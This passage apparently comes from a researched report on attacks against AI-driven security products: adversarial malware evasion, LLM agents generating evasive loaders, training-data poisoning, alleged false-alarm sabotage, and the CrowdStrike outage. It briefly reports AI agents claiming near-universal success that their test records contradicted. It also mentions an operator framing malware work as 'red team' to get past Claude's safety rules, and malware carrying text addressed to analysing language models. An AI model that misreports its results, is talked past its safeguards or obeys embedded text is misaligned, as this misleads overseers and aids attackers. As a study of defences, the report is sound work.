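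The guarantee weakens detection. With no negative weights, the game in the example scores 8 again, so the vendor has to raise the threshold to 9 to let it through, which also lets through all malware that scores from 6 up to 9. The vendor also has to discard many useful features. For instance, the share of a file that consists of a certain character can't be used safely, because an attacker can lower it by adding other characters. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features, while a standard set has several thousand. Their proof covers an attacker who has only the finished program, but someone with the malware's source code can remove suspicious features as well as add harmless ones.

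A vendor can instead keep the ordinary features and train the classifier on malware altered to evade it. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker alter malware until the classifier missed it, added the successful files to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated the cycle. The attacker succeeded up to 90% of the time against ordinary classifiers and ones retrained only once. After the repeated cycle, it succeeded between 0% and 1.89% of the time, and in some cases each success took about a hundred times as many attempts.

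These are the best figures among recent defences, but Jurečková and colleagues used the same attack program for training and testing, and covered only three malware families. The result shows that a vendor can defend against an attack program it already has. A less tailored defence, described in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), kept 91% accuracy on unaltered files, but attacks on it still succeeded 31–37% of the time.

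### Attacks on commercial products in 2025 and 2026

A classifier that judges files is only one part of an EDR product, which also monitors how programs behave as they run. According to Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, the leading products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, often in place of the customer's rules. Outsiders can test whether malware gets past the whole product but usually can't tell which part failed.

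In August 2025 Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank presented Dante-7B, a small language model that writes loaders, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Loaders are programs that start an attacker's main code on a victim's machine. Avery trained the model by trial and error against Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, rewarding it for loaders that worked and set off few alerts. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* reports that just over 8% of the model's attempts worked without causing any alert, at a fraction of a cent each. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 49% chance of at least one success, and Outflank did find a substantial improvement with eight tries.

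*Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025) reports that the computing for training cost $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. The two stages ran for 69 hours, so the three months of training reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* must refer to the whole project. Avery wrote no loaders for the model to copy, and concluded that someone who does not know how to evade a product could train a model to do it.

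A year later, attackers no longer needed to train a model. *Mutate to Bypass* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a group of AI agents a library of published evasion techniques and detection rules, and let them revise each loader up to five times after seeing how a product reacted. The study tested seven commercial products at default settings, using three payloads (the main code that a loader starts) and 30 runs for each combination of product and payload. A run succeeded if the payload made a stable connection to its operator without triggering an alert. The standard payload came from Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool that most security products are well equipped to detect.

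| Product | Success with the standard payload | Success with all three payloads | The same files a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender antivirus | 90.0% | 87.8% | 76.7% |
| Trend Micro | 86.7% | 85.6% | 73.3% |
| McAfee | 83.3% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Kaspersky EDR | 53.3% | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| Avira | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| Elastic Security | 16.7% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Bitdefender EDR | 13.3% | 50.0% | 37.8% |

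With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a successful evasion using the standard payload cost about 3 cents in model fees against Windows Defender and 27 cents against Bitdefender. Even two very small open models, which anyone can run privately, evaded Defender at least 80% of the time for a fraction of a cent, though neither ever evaded Bitdefender or Elastic. Without the library, their success rates against Defender fell from 80% to 33% and from 83% to 53%.

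The highest rates in the table are for ordinary antivirus software. Windows Defender antivirus is a different product from the Defender for Endpoint that Avery attacked, so the 90% and the 8% do not measure progress over a year. Yuan and colleagues also tried Dante-7B and got much worse results than Outflank had. Only 14 of its 300 attempts produced a program, and one of those got past Defender antivirus. Their own test ended once the connection was made, before an intruder would have started stealing passwords or copying files, and no analyst was watching. The figures therefore overstate an attacker's chance of completing an intrusion unnoticed. But each attempt costs only a few cents, so an attacker can afford to fail often.

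One of their results resembles the Cylance bypass, in that the attacker benefits from trust the product has given to something else. Malicious code that ran inside a legitimate program got past Kaspersky's EDR 85% of the time, compared with 11% for code that ran as its own program. Attempts to blind the product's sensors set off the most alerts. Some malware, such as a sample Check Point Research found in June 2025, also carries text addressed to the language models that may analyse it.

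### Disclosure and concealment

Ashkenazy and Zini published their method, presented it at a conference that September, and released the text that had fooled the model. They did not warn BlackBerry first, because they regarded the bypass as a weakness of the approach rather than a software vulnerability. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) criticised this, since researchers normally warn the vendor first to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a bet that its share price will fall. Nothing suggests that Ashkenazy and Zini made such a bet. In their article, they argued against marketing AI as a "silver bullet", and they wanted customers to think less of such claims. Publication also gave BlackBerry what it needed to fix the flaw, so publishing would have made little sense for anyone who hoped to keep using the bypass.

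A criminal with the same method would keep it secret, as a spy would, and would not try to damage the product's reputation. Yuan and colleagues found that products began detecting their files much sooner if the team had uploaded them to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Criminals who cannot evade a defence sometimes try to disable it. Klopsch, an analyst at the security company Sophos, described a tool that a gang tried to use for this in a failed ransomware attack in May 2024. Disabling a defence is more noticeable than evading it, but the aim is still to carry out the ransomware attack.

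In May 2026 Sophos found a criminal doing this kind of testing. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that developed malware and tested it against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Windows Defender on separate virtual machines. In days, the agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques, which would have taken a person weeks. They claimed almost universal success in their notes, but the test records did not support this, according to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*. A human still directed and reviewed the work.

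The project was labelled a "red team" framework in its files. Red teams carry out authorised attacks to test a customer's defences. Sophos thinks the operator probably chose the label to get around the safety rules of Claude, the model behind some of the agents. Its analysts inferred a criminal purpose from the operator's links to ransomware and data theft, rather than from the evasion tools alone, which a legitimate tester could also have had.

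## Causing false alarms: the alleged sabotage of antivirus products, 2009–2015

The criminal whose test machines Sophos found in May 2026 wanted malware to pass as harmless. An attacker can also do the opposite and make a security product block harmless files. In August 2015 Reuters reported that, according to two anonymous former employees, the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had done this to its competitors for years. The company denied it. Such attacks certainly happened, because Microsoft had publicly described them two years earlier. Microsoft did not name a culprit, and by 2015 nobody else had identified one.

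The products were automated detection systems, not AI in the modern sense. Software sorted incoming files, compared them with known malware and wrote new signatures, often without an analyst's review. Much of its evidence consisted of files and verdicts from strangers and competitors. This reliance on outsiders was a weakness, and a classifier that learns from shared samples has it too.

### How false verdicts spread between companies

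As the volume of malware grew, antivirus companies began to license each other's engines, swap samples and send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a public scanning service that shares them with the companies. This helped the companies find new malware sooner, but it also let them copy competitors' verdicts instead of examining files themselves.

A German computer magazine tested how far the copying went. It created a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to Kalkuhl (2010), a Kaspersky analyst. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless programs, adding fake detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies also detected those ten. A competitor, ESET, called the exercise "a little suspect" in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable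 shortcuts* (2010) and pointed out that several of the 14 had flagged only one or two files. But Kalkuhl and an ESET researcher soon signed a joint note, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, agreeing that false verdicts pass from vendor to vendor and distort product tests.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, got a similar result without adding any false detection. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov said this method cannot fool a company that analyses every file itself.

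These experiments did customers little harm. Kaspersky Lab (2015) described its 20 files as "absolutely clean, useless and harmless", and nobody needed them for work. The same copying would do real damage if the file closely resembled a program on millions of computers.

### What the former employees alleged

Joseph Menn's Reuters investigation, which iTnews ran in full as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, reports the allegation that Kaspersky was already sabotaging competitors and stepped up the campaign when its complaints about copying changed little. According to the former employees, company researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how competitors' engines worked. They would take a common program, add code that made it look infected, and send it anonymously to VirusTotal. A competitor's software would label the doctored file malicious. If the genuine program was similar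 enough to the doctored file, the software would label it malicious too, and disable or delete it on customers' computers.

The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said Microsoft was a useful target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts. By their account, the campaign ran on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said the company acted because Eugene Kaspersky, its co-founder, regarded copying as theft and because it wanted a larger market share.

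Two weeks later, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) described emails that Eugene Kaspersky had supposedly written in 2009. In one he accused AVG of poaching his managers and wrote, "More and more I get the desire to smack them with their falses." In another he credited a similar trick with the company's success in China in 2002 and 2003. A former employee identified the Chinese target as Jiangmin, then one of the country's biggest antivirus companies. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said Kaspersky had faked some of its detections, knowing that Jiangmin would copy them, and that customers then moved to Kaspersky. If this is true, false alarms did win customers for a competitor, but the evidence is an anonymous source and a disputed email.

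Kaspersky Lab said it had never run such a campaign and called the conduct described "unethical, dishonest and illegal". In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said the emails "may not be legitimate". Even if genuine, they show only that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to attack AVG, not that anyone did. The former employees declined to describe any particular attack in detail.

In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that his own company had been a victim. In November 2012 its products wrongly flagged software from the gaming platform Steam and the internet companies Mail.ru and Tencent. For months somebody had been sending in copies of those programs with malicious code added, and the company's system had stored them as malware. The false alarms began when the programs' owners released updates, which the system flagged because they were too similar to the stored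 copies. The company declined to give Reuters the samples.

Sharov also doubted the allegation, even though he ran a competing business. He questioned its timing, since relations between the United States and Russia were deteriorating and Washington was considering sanctions over hacking.

### What Microsoft, AVG and Avast confirmed

On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), a conference abstract by two Microsoft researchers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. It then found that somebody had fed its automated systems hundreds of altered clean files the day before the false alarms. The files contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft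 and other vendors use to recognise malware.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of talk slides, reports about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 files of crafted junk from 29 April onwards. The sender uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft never saw the files in circulation, but many vendors wrote signatures for them and passed them on. Two appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, which gave vendors another reason to detect them.

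Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's automation in the first wave and in its signatures in the second. They described a deliberate false alarm against a chosen program as a possible later step. When they looked for one in the preceding three months, they found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft did not conclude that the attacker had wanted the false alarms, so the printer incident may have been a side effect of probing.

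The other two companies gave Reuters less detail. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. Its chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

All three companies confirmed that somebody had attacked them, but they did not accuse Kaspersky and would not comment on the allegation. According to iTnews, Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness.

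AVG's dates match the peak that the former employees described, but this only weakly supports their account. People who worked in the antivirus industry could have known about the waves without causing them, and the dates would fit any other attacker active in those years.

The defences improved fairly quickly. Microsoft's systems stopped giving extra weight to files that other vendors had detected, and began to recognise crafted clean files. AVG set up filters. Another crafted file got through in December 2013, but a Microsoft report that Secure Hunter (2014) reposted put the impact of wrong detections that month at one in 100,000, compared with nearer one in a million normally. By 2015 security executives regarded false positives as a much smaller problem.

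### Poisoned malware samples and spam reports

Machine-learning defences have had similar trouble with shared data. The American non-profit research organisation MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems in *ATLAS* (2020), which includes a 2020 case called VirusTotal Poisoning. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee's researchers found that somebody had run an original file through a tool that rewrites a program's code, and that many of the resulting variants had reached a sample-sharing platform within a short time. The variants had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Some would not run, but security products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

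An early version of the case study, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, adds that several vendors made this mistake and that the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognise the family. A model trained on broken copies might learn the wrong features, and then miss real ransomware or flag harmless files. But the only documented harm is the mislabelling of junk files that nobody needed to run. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the record, lists the attacker as unknown. The upload could have been sabotage or just a test of the rewriting tool.

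Google has described much clearer attempts to corrupt a learning system. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who report messages as spam or as legitimate. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammers regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The objective is clear from the false reports themselves, because they would teach the filter to let spam through. An attacker who wanted false alarms would instead report legitimate mail as spam.

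Poisoning can also make a spam filter block legitimate mail, as in the NIST taxonomy's example, and the attacker may need little access. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a learning filter, useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and testing the new one on a fixed set of known messages before release. The last two measures can catch a poisoned model even if nobody noticed the poisoned data.

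### A calculation with 900 extra false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's security software checks a million files a day. Of these, 100 are malicious, and the software catches 95. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so 95 of its 195 alerts (49%) are real. An attacker then causes another 900 false alarms a day.

| | Normal day | Day with 900 induced false alarms |
|---|---|---|
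| Malicious files caught | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total alerts | 195 | 1,095 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of all files judged correctly | 99.99% | 99.90% |

The vendor can still truthfully advertise 95% detection and 99.9% accuracy. Almost all the files are harmless, so the attack's tiny increase in the error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are malicious files.

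If the software blocks files automatically, each false alarm also interrupts somebody's work. Suppose a wrong block costs the company $100, and blocking a malicious file saves $500 compared with only sending an alert. On a normal day, automatic blocking saves 95 × $500 = $47,500 and costs 100 × $100 = $10,000, so the company should keep it on. During the attack it still saves $47,500 but costs 1,000 × $100 = $100,000. A sensible team would switch automatic blocking off, even though the software is catching as much malware as before.

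Each of the 95 detected files can then run until an analyst reads its alert. If the team can review only 195 alerts a day and picks them at random, it will reach about 17 of the 95. In practice, the team would do better by reviewing the most serious alerts first, unless the attacker had made the false alarms look serious too.

If all 900 alarms concern the same printer installer, the team can make an exception for that file and return to normal work. An attacker who wants lasting damage therefore needs many different files, or a new wave each time the vendor fixes the last one, which is roughly what AVG described.

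MITRE lists this kind of flooding as "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data". The July 2026 edition of its catalogue rates the technique "Feasible", whereas it rates prompt injection "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. The entry now also covers attacks that make an AI agent produce large numbers of trivial actions needing human approval, which gives the approvers the same problem as the analysts in the example. Unlike the NIST taxonomy, the catalogue also includes loss of trust as an aim, defining one group of attacks partly by the attacker's wish to "erode confidence in" an AI system.

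### Who gains from false alarms

VirusTotal (2015) warned that false positives can stop people from finishing important work, overwhelm the support staff of the wrongly flagged program, and badly damage the antivirus vendor's reputation. Several kinds of attacker could want one or more of these effects.

A competitor gains if customers leave the attacked product and buy its own. It would probably target its closest rivals, spare its own product, and cause false alarms about programs that the rivals' customers use. Its staff already understand antivirus engines, but the work takes skilled people weeks, so it should leave traces inside the company. Investigators might find work assignments, test results, or salespeople who warned customers about a rival's false alarms before they happened.

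A criminal who uses false alarms to hide a break-in needs them at one organisation, for as long as the break-in lasts. The best evidence of this motive would be a real intrusion on the same network during the false alarms. A criminal might also cause false alarms so that the vendor loosens the rule that catches the criminal's malware. In that case, the false alarms would all come from one rule, and the malware it used to catch would spread soon afterwards. Eugene Kaspersky writes that antivirus companies met privately in 2013 and discussed the related theory that a powerful attacker was adjusting its malware to avoid the main products. He writes that they also considered whether another antivirus company might be responsible.

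A state that wants an adversary to abandon a product, as Hoffman predicted, does not need any particular competitor to benefit. It might attack every vendor that one government relies on and leave its own country's vendors alone. It would also gain from publicity, so investigators could look for a press or social media campaign that began suspiciously early or included details outsiders were unlikely to know. But without intercepted orders, a state campaign could look much like a commercial one, especially if a company from the same country gained customers. The state would also rely on customers leaving after a failure, and they did not necessarily leave after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

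The intended victim may be the company whose software is blocked, rather than the antivirus vendor. Somebody with a grudge against Brother or Steam, for example, could use antivirus software to disable their programs. Other attackers may only want to cause disruption, as Vlcek suspected at Avast. Bursztein gives examples of people turning feedback systems against legitimate targets, including users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's score.

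Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from a manipulation is responsible for it. Google has often seen attackers promote innocent people's content with fake activity, either to hide their own content or to get those people punished. By the same reasoning, a gain in Kaspersky's market share would not prove that it sabotaged its competitors. The attack Kaspersky reported in 2012 does not clear the company either, since a saboteur could send itself bad files to avoid suspicion.

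The evidence from 2013 fits an attacker who was studying how antivirus automation worked. The attacker sent files to many vendors, hid behind Tor and tried one technique after another. Neither Microsoft nor Reuters reported an intrusion that the false alarms might have hidden. A competitor, a criminal group or an intelligence agency could have had reasons to do this research. The former employees described a motive and said they knew of the operation from inside the company. Their account would be strong evidence if others could check it, but they remained anonymous, the company disputed the emails, and Reuters could not connect the account to the files that had deceived Microsoft.

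## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a test of how customers react to failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The fault was in a content update (a file of detection rules) rather than a machine-learning model, and according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the company released the file "as part of regular operations".

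The accident is still a useful test. Anyone who tries to ruin a security product's reputation, with false alarms or by other means, is counting on customers to leave when they see it fail. CrowdStrike's product failed about as visibly as a security product can, and the company had to publish its sales figures every quarter.

### How the update crashed the machines

CrowdStrike sells an EDR product called Falcon, which runs a program called a sensor on each customer's machine. CrowdStrike builds trained models into each new version of the sensor. Between versions, it sends out smaller files of rules its engineers write to catch new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI.

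The mistake dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. The company's tests also used wildcards there, so they missed the mismatch.

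On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules approved it because the program was designed to rely on the definition and to expect 21 values from the sensor. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, which caused a fault.

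When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program closes. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike puts a driver there because from there it can see every process and file, and can block malware before the malware runs. The driver also loads early in start-up, so many machines crashed again whenever somebody restarted them.

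Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). These included computers that airlines and other large organisations relied on to operate. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that attackers could not have used the flaw to run code or gain higher privileges. CrowdStrike was assessing its own product, although it had the analysis peer reviewed.

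### What customers did

Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after the outage. The *Earnings call transcript* gives a gross retention rate of 97% for the quarter to January 2025. Gross retention is the share of recurring revenue from a year earlier that a company has kept, not counting extra sales to the same customers. Net retention includes those sales. CrowdStrike's annual report for the year to January 2026 puts it at 112% in January 2025 and 115% a year later. This means that for every $100 customers were paying in January 2024, the same group was paying $112 a year later, even though some had left.

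Total sales kept growing too. CrowdStrike reported that both retention rates rose again in the quarter ending July 2026. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026) summarises the filing for the following quarter, which CrowdStrike released the day it announced its largest acquisition.

| Quarter ending | Revenue in the quarter | Annual recurring revenue | Growth in recurring revenue over a year |
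|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1.06bn | $4.24bn | 23% |
| October 2025 | $1.23bn | $4.92bn | 23% |
| January 2026 | $1.31bn | $5.25bn | 24% |
| July 2026 | $1.47bn | $5.84bn | 25% |
| October 2026 | $1.58bn | $6.26bn | 27% |

New business did suffer for a while. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that it added $265 million of recurring revenue between August and October 2025, 73% more than in the same months of 2024, the first full quarter after the outage. This implies that it added about $153 million in that 2024 quarter, compared with an average of about $218 million in the other three quarters of that financial year. The comparison is rough because sales vary with the season, but it is consistent with the company's own account that customers took longer to decide, some put off purchases or cancelled, and competitors "aggressively approached" the rest.

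CrowdStrike also offered customers discounts, extra modules, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions to keep them, which held down what it later earned from them. The 97% therefore partly measures how many customers would stay when offered better terms. Separately, the company recorded $177.8 million in outage costs after insurance over two financial years, about 2% of its revenue in that period.

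These figures come from CrowdStrike, which has an interest in looking financially healthy. It can count an expired contract as recurring revenue if the customer is still discussing renewal. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information about the outage and about how it reported recurring revenue from certain customers. Even so, disputed accounting for some contracts would be unlikely to hide a mass departure of customers for more than two years.

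The lawsuits have done CrowdStrike little damage so far. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed a case brought by airline passengers, and in January 2026 it dismissed the shareholders' case. The shareholders did not appeal, and the passengers' appeal was still pending when the annual report came out. But a judge in Georgia let part of Delta Air Lines' claim go ahead in May 2025. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to April 2026 still lists the outage first among its risks. Companies write these lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the outage's position is weak evidence of continuing harm.

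### Changes to updates and to Windows

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. It also now releases each new rule file to a small test group, then to successively larger groups of customers, and withdraws it if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install these files.

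Staged release also offers some protection against sabotage. CrowdStrike says it watches for sudden rises in false positives, among other problems, at each stage, so a rule that an attacker had tricked the company into writing might harm only a few machines. But customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack technique, and speed was the reason for sending out rules separately.

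New versions of Windows let security products do more of their work outside the kernel, and CrowdStrike says it updates its sensor to use this. If a product made CrowdStrike's mistake outside the kernel, it would crash without crashing the computer. But vendors have used the kernel because it gives them a better view of the machine, and CrowdStrike warned in August 2024 that "significant work" remained before a strong product could work without a kernel driver.

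### How far the result extends to sabotage

The outage is good evidence against the simplest form of the trust-damaging strategy, in which one spectacular failure drives customers away, because a saboteur would struggle to cause a worse failure than the one on 19 July. However, CrowdStrike is only one company, and an unusually strong one.

Some customers probably stayed because of switching costs and contracts. A large organisation that changes its EDR product has to install new software on every machine, rewrite its procedures and retrain its analysts. CrowdStrike's subscriptions usually last one to three years, and customers can't cancel most of them early. A customer who signed for three years in June 2024 will not reach a renewal date until June 2027. The revenue figures also change slowly because the company spreads each subscription's revenue over the length of the contract.

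Newer AI products have less of this protection. Most practitioners in Bromiley's survey did not yet have a mature deployment, and an organisation can end a trial far more cheaply than it can replace its EDR software. CrowdStrike's figures are consistent with this, because the outage slowed new purchases much more noticeably than it reduced existing ones. An attacker who wants fewer organisations to adopt AI-based defence is mainly trying to influence those that have not yet bought it. The outage suggests that such an attacker could delay them, though CrowdStrike's sales had recovered strongly within about a year.

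The outage was also easy for customers to forgive. CrowdStrike published a full explanation within three weeks, and the cause was a mistake it could fix once. Nobody had reason to think that Falcon was bad at detecting attacks or that its AI was to blame. Repeated sabotage would be harder to explain away, particularly if each fix led to a new wave of errors, as happened to AVG with doctored files. It is less clear how customers would react if the attacker were known. They might sympathise with a vendor that a foreign state had attacked, or conclude that a security company that cannot protect itself is not worth paying.

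Retention also doesn't measure whether customers weaken their own defences, which Hoffman's forecast depends on. A customer can do that and still renew the subscription. The company's filings therefore show that customers kept buying Falcon, but not whether they came to rely on it less.

### Government bans on foreign security products

Governments can reduce the use of a security product more directly by banning it. The United States did this to Kaspersky, the Russian company that former employees had accused of sabotaging its competitors. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and on 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department banned their sale to anyone in the country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024).

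Thompson Hine's *BIS Prohibition on Kaspersky Products* (2024) notes that Kaspersky could make no new agreements from 20 July, which happened to be the day after CrowdStrike's outage. It had to stop sending updates on 29 September. The government set no penalty for people who kept the software, but urged them to change vendors and warned that they continued to use it at their own risk. Without updates, antivirus software soon misses new malware, so users had a strong reason to leave.

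The Bureau of Industry and Security based the ban on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, not on the alleged false alarms. Russian law could oblige the company to hand over customers' data, and its software had enough access to install malware or withhold updates. Other companies had also built the software into their products, so some users might not know they had it.

The evidence for a similar Chinese measure is weaker. Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) relied on three unnamed people who had heard about the instruction. They said it covered more than a dozen vendors and that the authorities feared the software could send confidential information abroad. Two named VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, and the third gave a longer list that included CrowdStrike and SentinelOne. Chinese regulators had not responded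 by publication, and Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the instruction.

On 6 August 2026, China's internet regulator announced a security review of products from Palo Alto, one of the vendors, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The review makes the January report more believable but doesn't confirm it. It also suggests that any instruction was not a complete ban, because Palo Alto was still selling products in China seven months after that report.

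Banning a specific product almost certainly reduces its use within a government's own territory more than hacking it would. The American order ended Kaspersky's legal sales in the country, whereas CrowdStrike kept 97% of its existing recurring revenue over the twelve months that included the outage. But a ban has little effect where the product is not already in use. CrowdStrike told Reuters that it did not sell into China and could "only be negligibly affected", and SentinelOne reported no direct revenue there.

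Bans also do little to reduce AI-based defence as a whole. American users could replace Kaspersky with another product, and Chinese companies can buy from domestic vendors such as 360 Security Technology. A state trying to weaken a rival would want people in the rival's country to stop using a product, but it cannot ban the product there. It would have to rely on persuasion or sabotage, or give the rival's government a reason to impose a ban itself. The Kaspersky case suggests that governments will ban a product because a foreign state might control it, even if the product has not failed.

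The threat of a ban may also affect what security companies publish about state hackers. In February 2026 Palo Alto described the group behind a worldwide espionage campaign only as "state-aligned" and operating from Asia. Hills (2026), in *Palo Alto Chose Not to Tie China to Hacking Campaign*, relays a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the matter said the company left out China's name for fear of retaliation. If they are right, the company's caution did not prevent the review in August, and a vendor's silence about who ordered an attack can reflect its commercial interests as well as a lack of evidence.

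## Attempts on the security company SentinelOne, 2024–2025

Security companies rarely discuss attacks on themselves, and Palo Alto's reported silence about China is typical. SentinelOne, another American security company, has published accounts of attempts against it. *Top Tier Target*, from April 2025, described how North Korean job applicants, ransomware groups and Chinese state-sponsored hackers had tried to get into the company or its products. *Follow the Smoke*, from June 2025, added technical evidence about the Chinese activity.

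SentinelOne makes EDR software that uses machine learning to detect and respond to attacks without waiting for a person. Its customers include government agencies and companies such as Amazon, Samsung and Bloomberg, according to TechRadar's *SentinelOne targeted by Chinese espionage campaign probing customers and infrastructure*. Alspach (2026) reports in *SentinelOne's AI Security Surge Driving 'Separation' From The Pack* that the company has since expanded into protecting AI agents and automating security operations centres.

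SentinelOne is describing attacks on itself, and a security vendor gains some prestige from having formidable enemies. The June report lists file fingerprints, domain names and server addresses that other researchers can check, but outsiders have to take the company's word that none of the attackers got in. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not recall another security company publishing such a detailed account of the threats it faced. Uren also disclosed that SentinelOne sponsors the podcast company behind his newsletter.

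### What access to a security vendor offers

An intruder at a security vendor could copy the detection rules or models and privately search them for gaps. SentinelOne says such an intruder could learn how thousands of organisations and millions of devices are protected.

A spy could use the data SentinelOne holds from customers' machines to find a particular ministry's computers, or to check whether their own malware on those computers had raised an alert.

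The part of the product most useful to a saboteur is the management console, where administrators change its settings. Anyone who controls the console can suppress alerts or switch off protection. Each customer has its own console access, so a stolen customer password normally exposes one organisation, but control of the vendor's own systems could expose many.

A campaign against another vendor's customers in autumn 2026 involved this kind of control. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026) describes intrusions at 22 organisations that managed their firewalls with Check Point servers. In one network, the intruders stole firewall databases, created a new security certificate and unloaded the security policies, which in effect turned off the firewalls' protection. They also tried to move further into the network,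 so they probably disabled the firewalls to make the intrusion easier. GreyNoise, the security company that found the campaign, did not attribute it to any known group.

### North Korean job applicants

By April 2025 SentinelOne had linked North Korea's IT workers to about 360 fake personas and more than 1,000 job applications. These workers use stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. Some applied to SentinelLabs, the team that produces the company's research on hackers. Recruiters and analysts kept some suspected applicants talking to learn how they responded to obstacles. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Espionage Crews Circle SentinelOne in Year-Long Reconnaissance Campaign* reports that the company hired none of them.

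The most likely motive is wages. SecurityWeek connects the personas to schemes that raise revenue for North Korea, and SentinelOne had earlier traced a network of front companies that helped to launder the money. But Alex Stamos, the company's chief information security officer, said on a podcast that SentinelOne was not the easiest place for the applicants to make money and that they had probably chosen it because many cryptocurrency companies use its products. An employee with the right access might help thieves reach those customers.

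Uren presents this as speculation, and the number of applications does little to support it. People who apply widely for remote technical jobs will send many applications to a large software company. Showing that SentinelOne attracted special interest would require comparing its figures with those of similar employers that do not sell security products, and the company published no such comparison. The applications to SentinelLabs are more suggestive, but those were technical jobs too. An applicant could also apply for the salary and find a use for the access later.

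### Ransomware groups that test against security products

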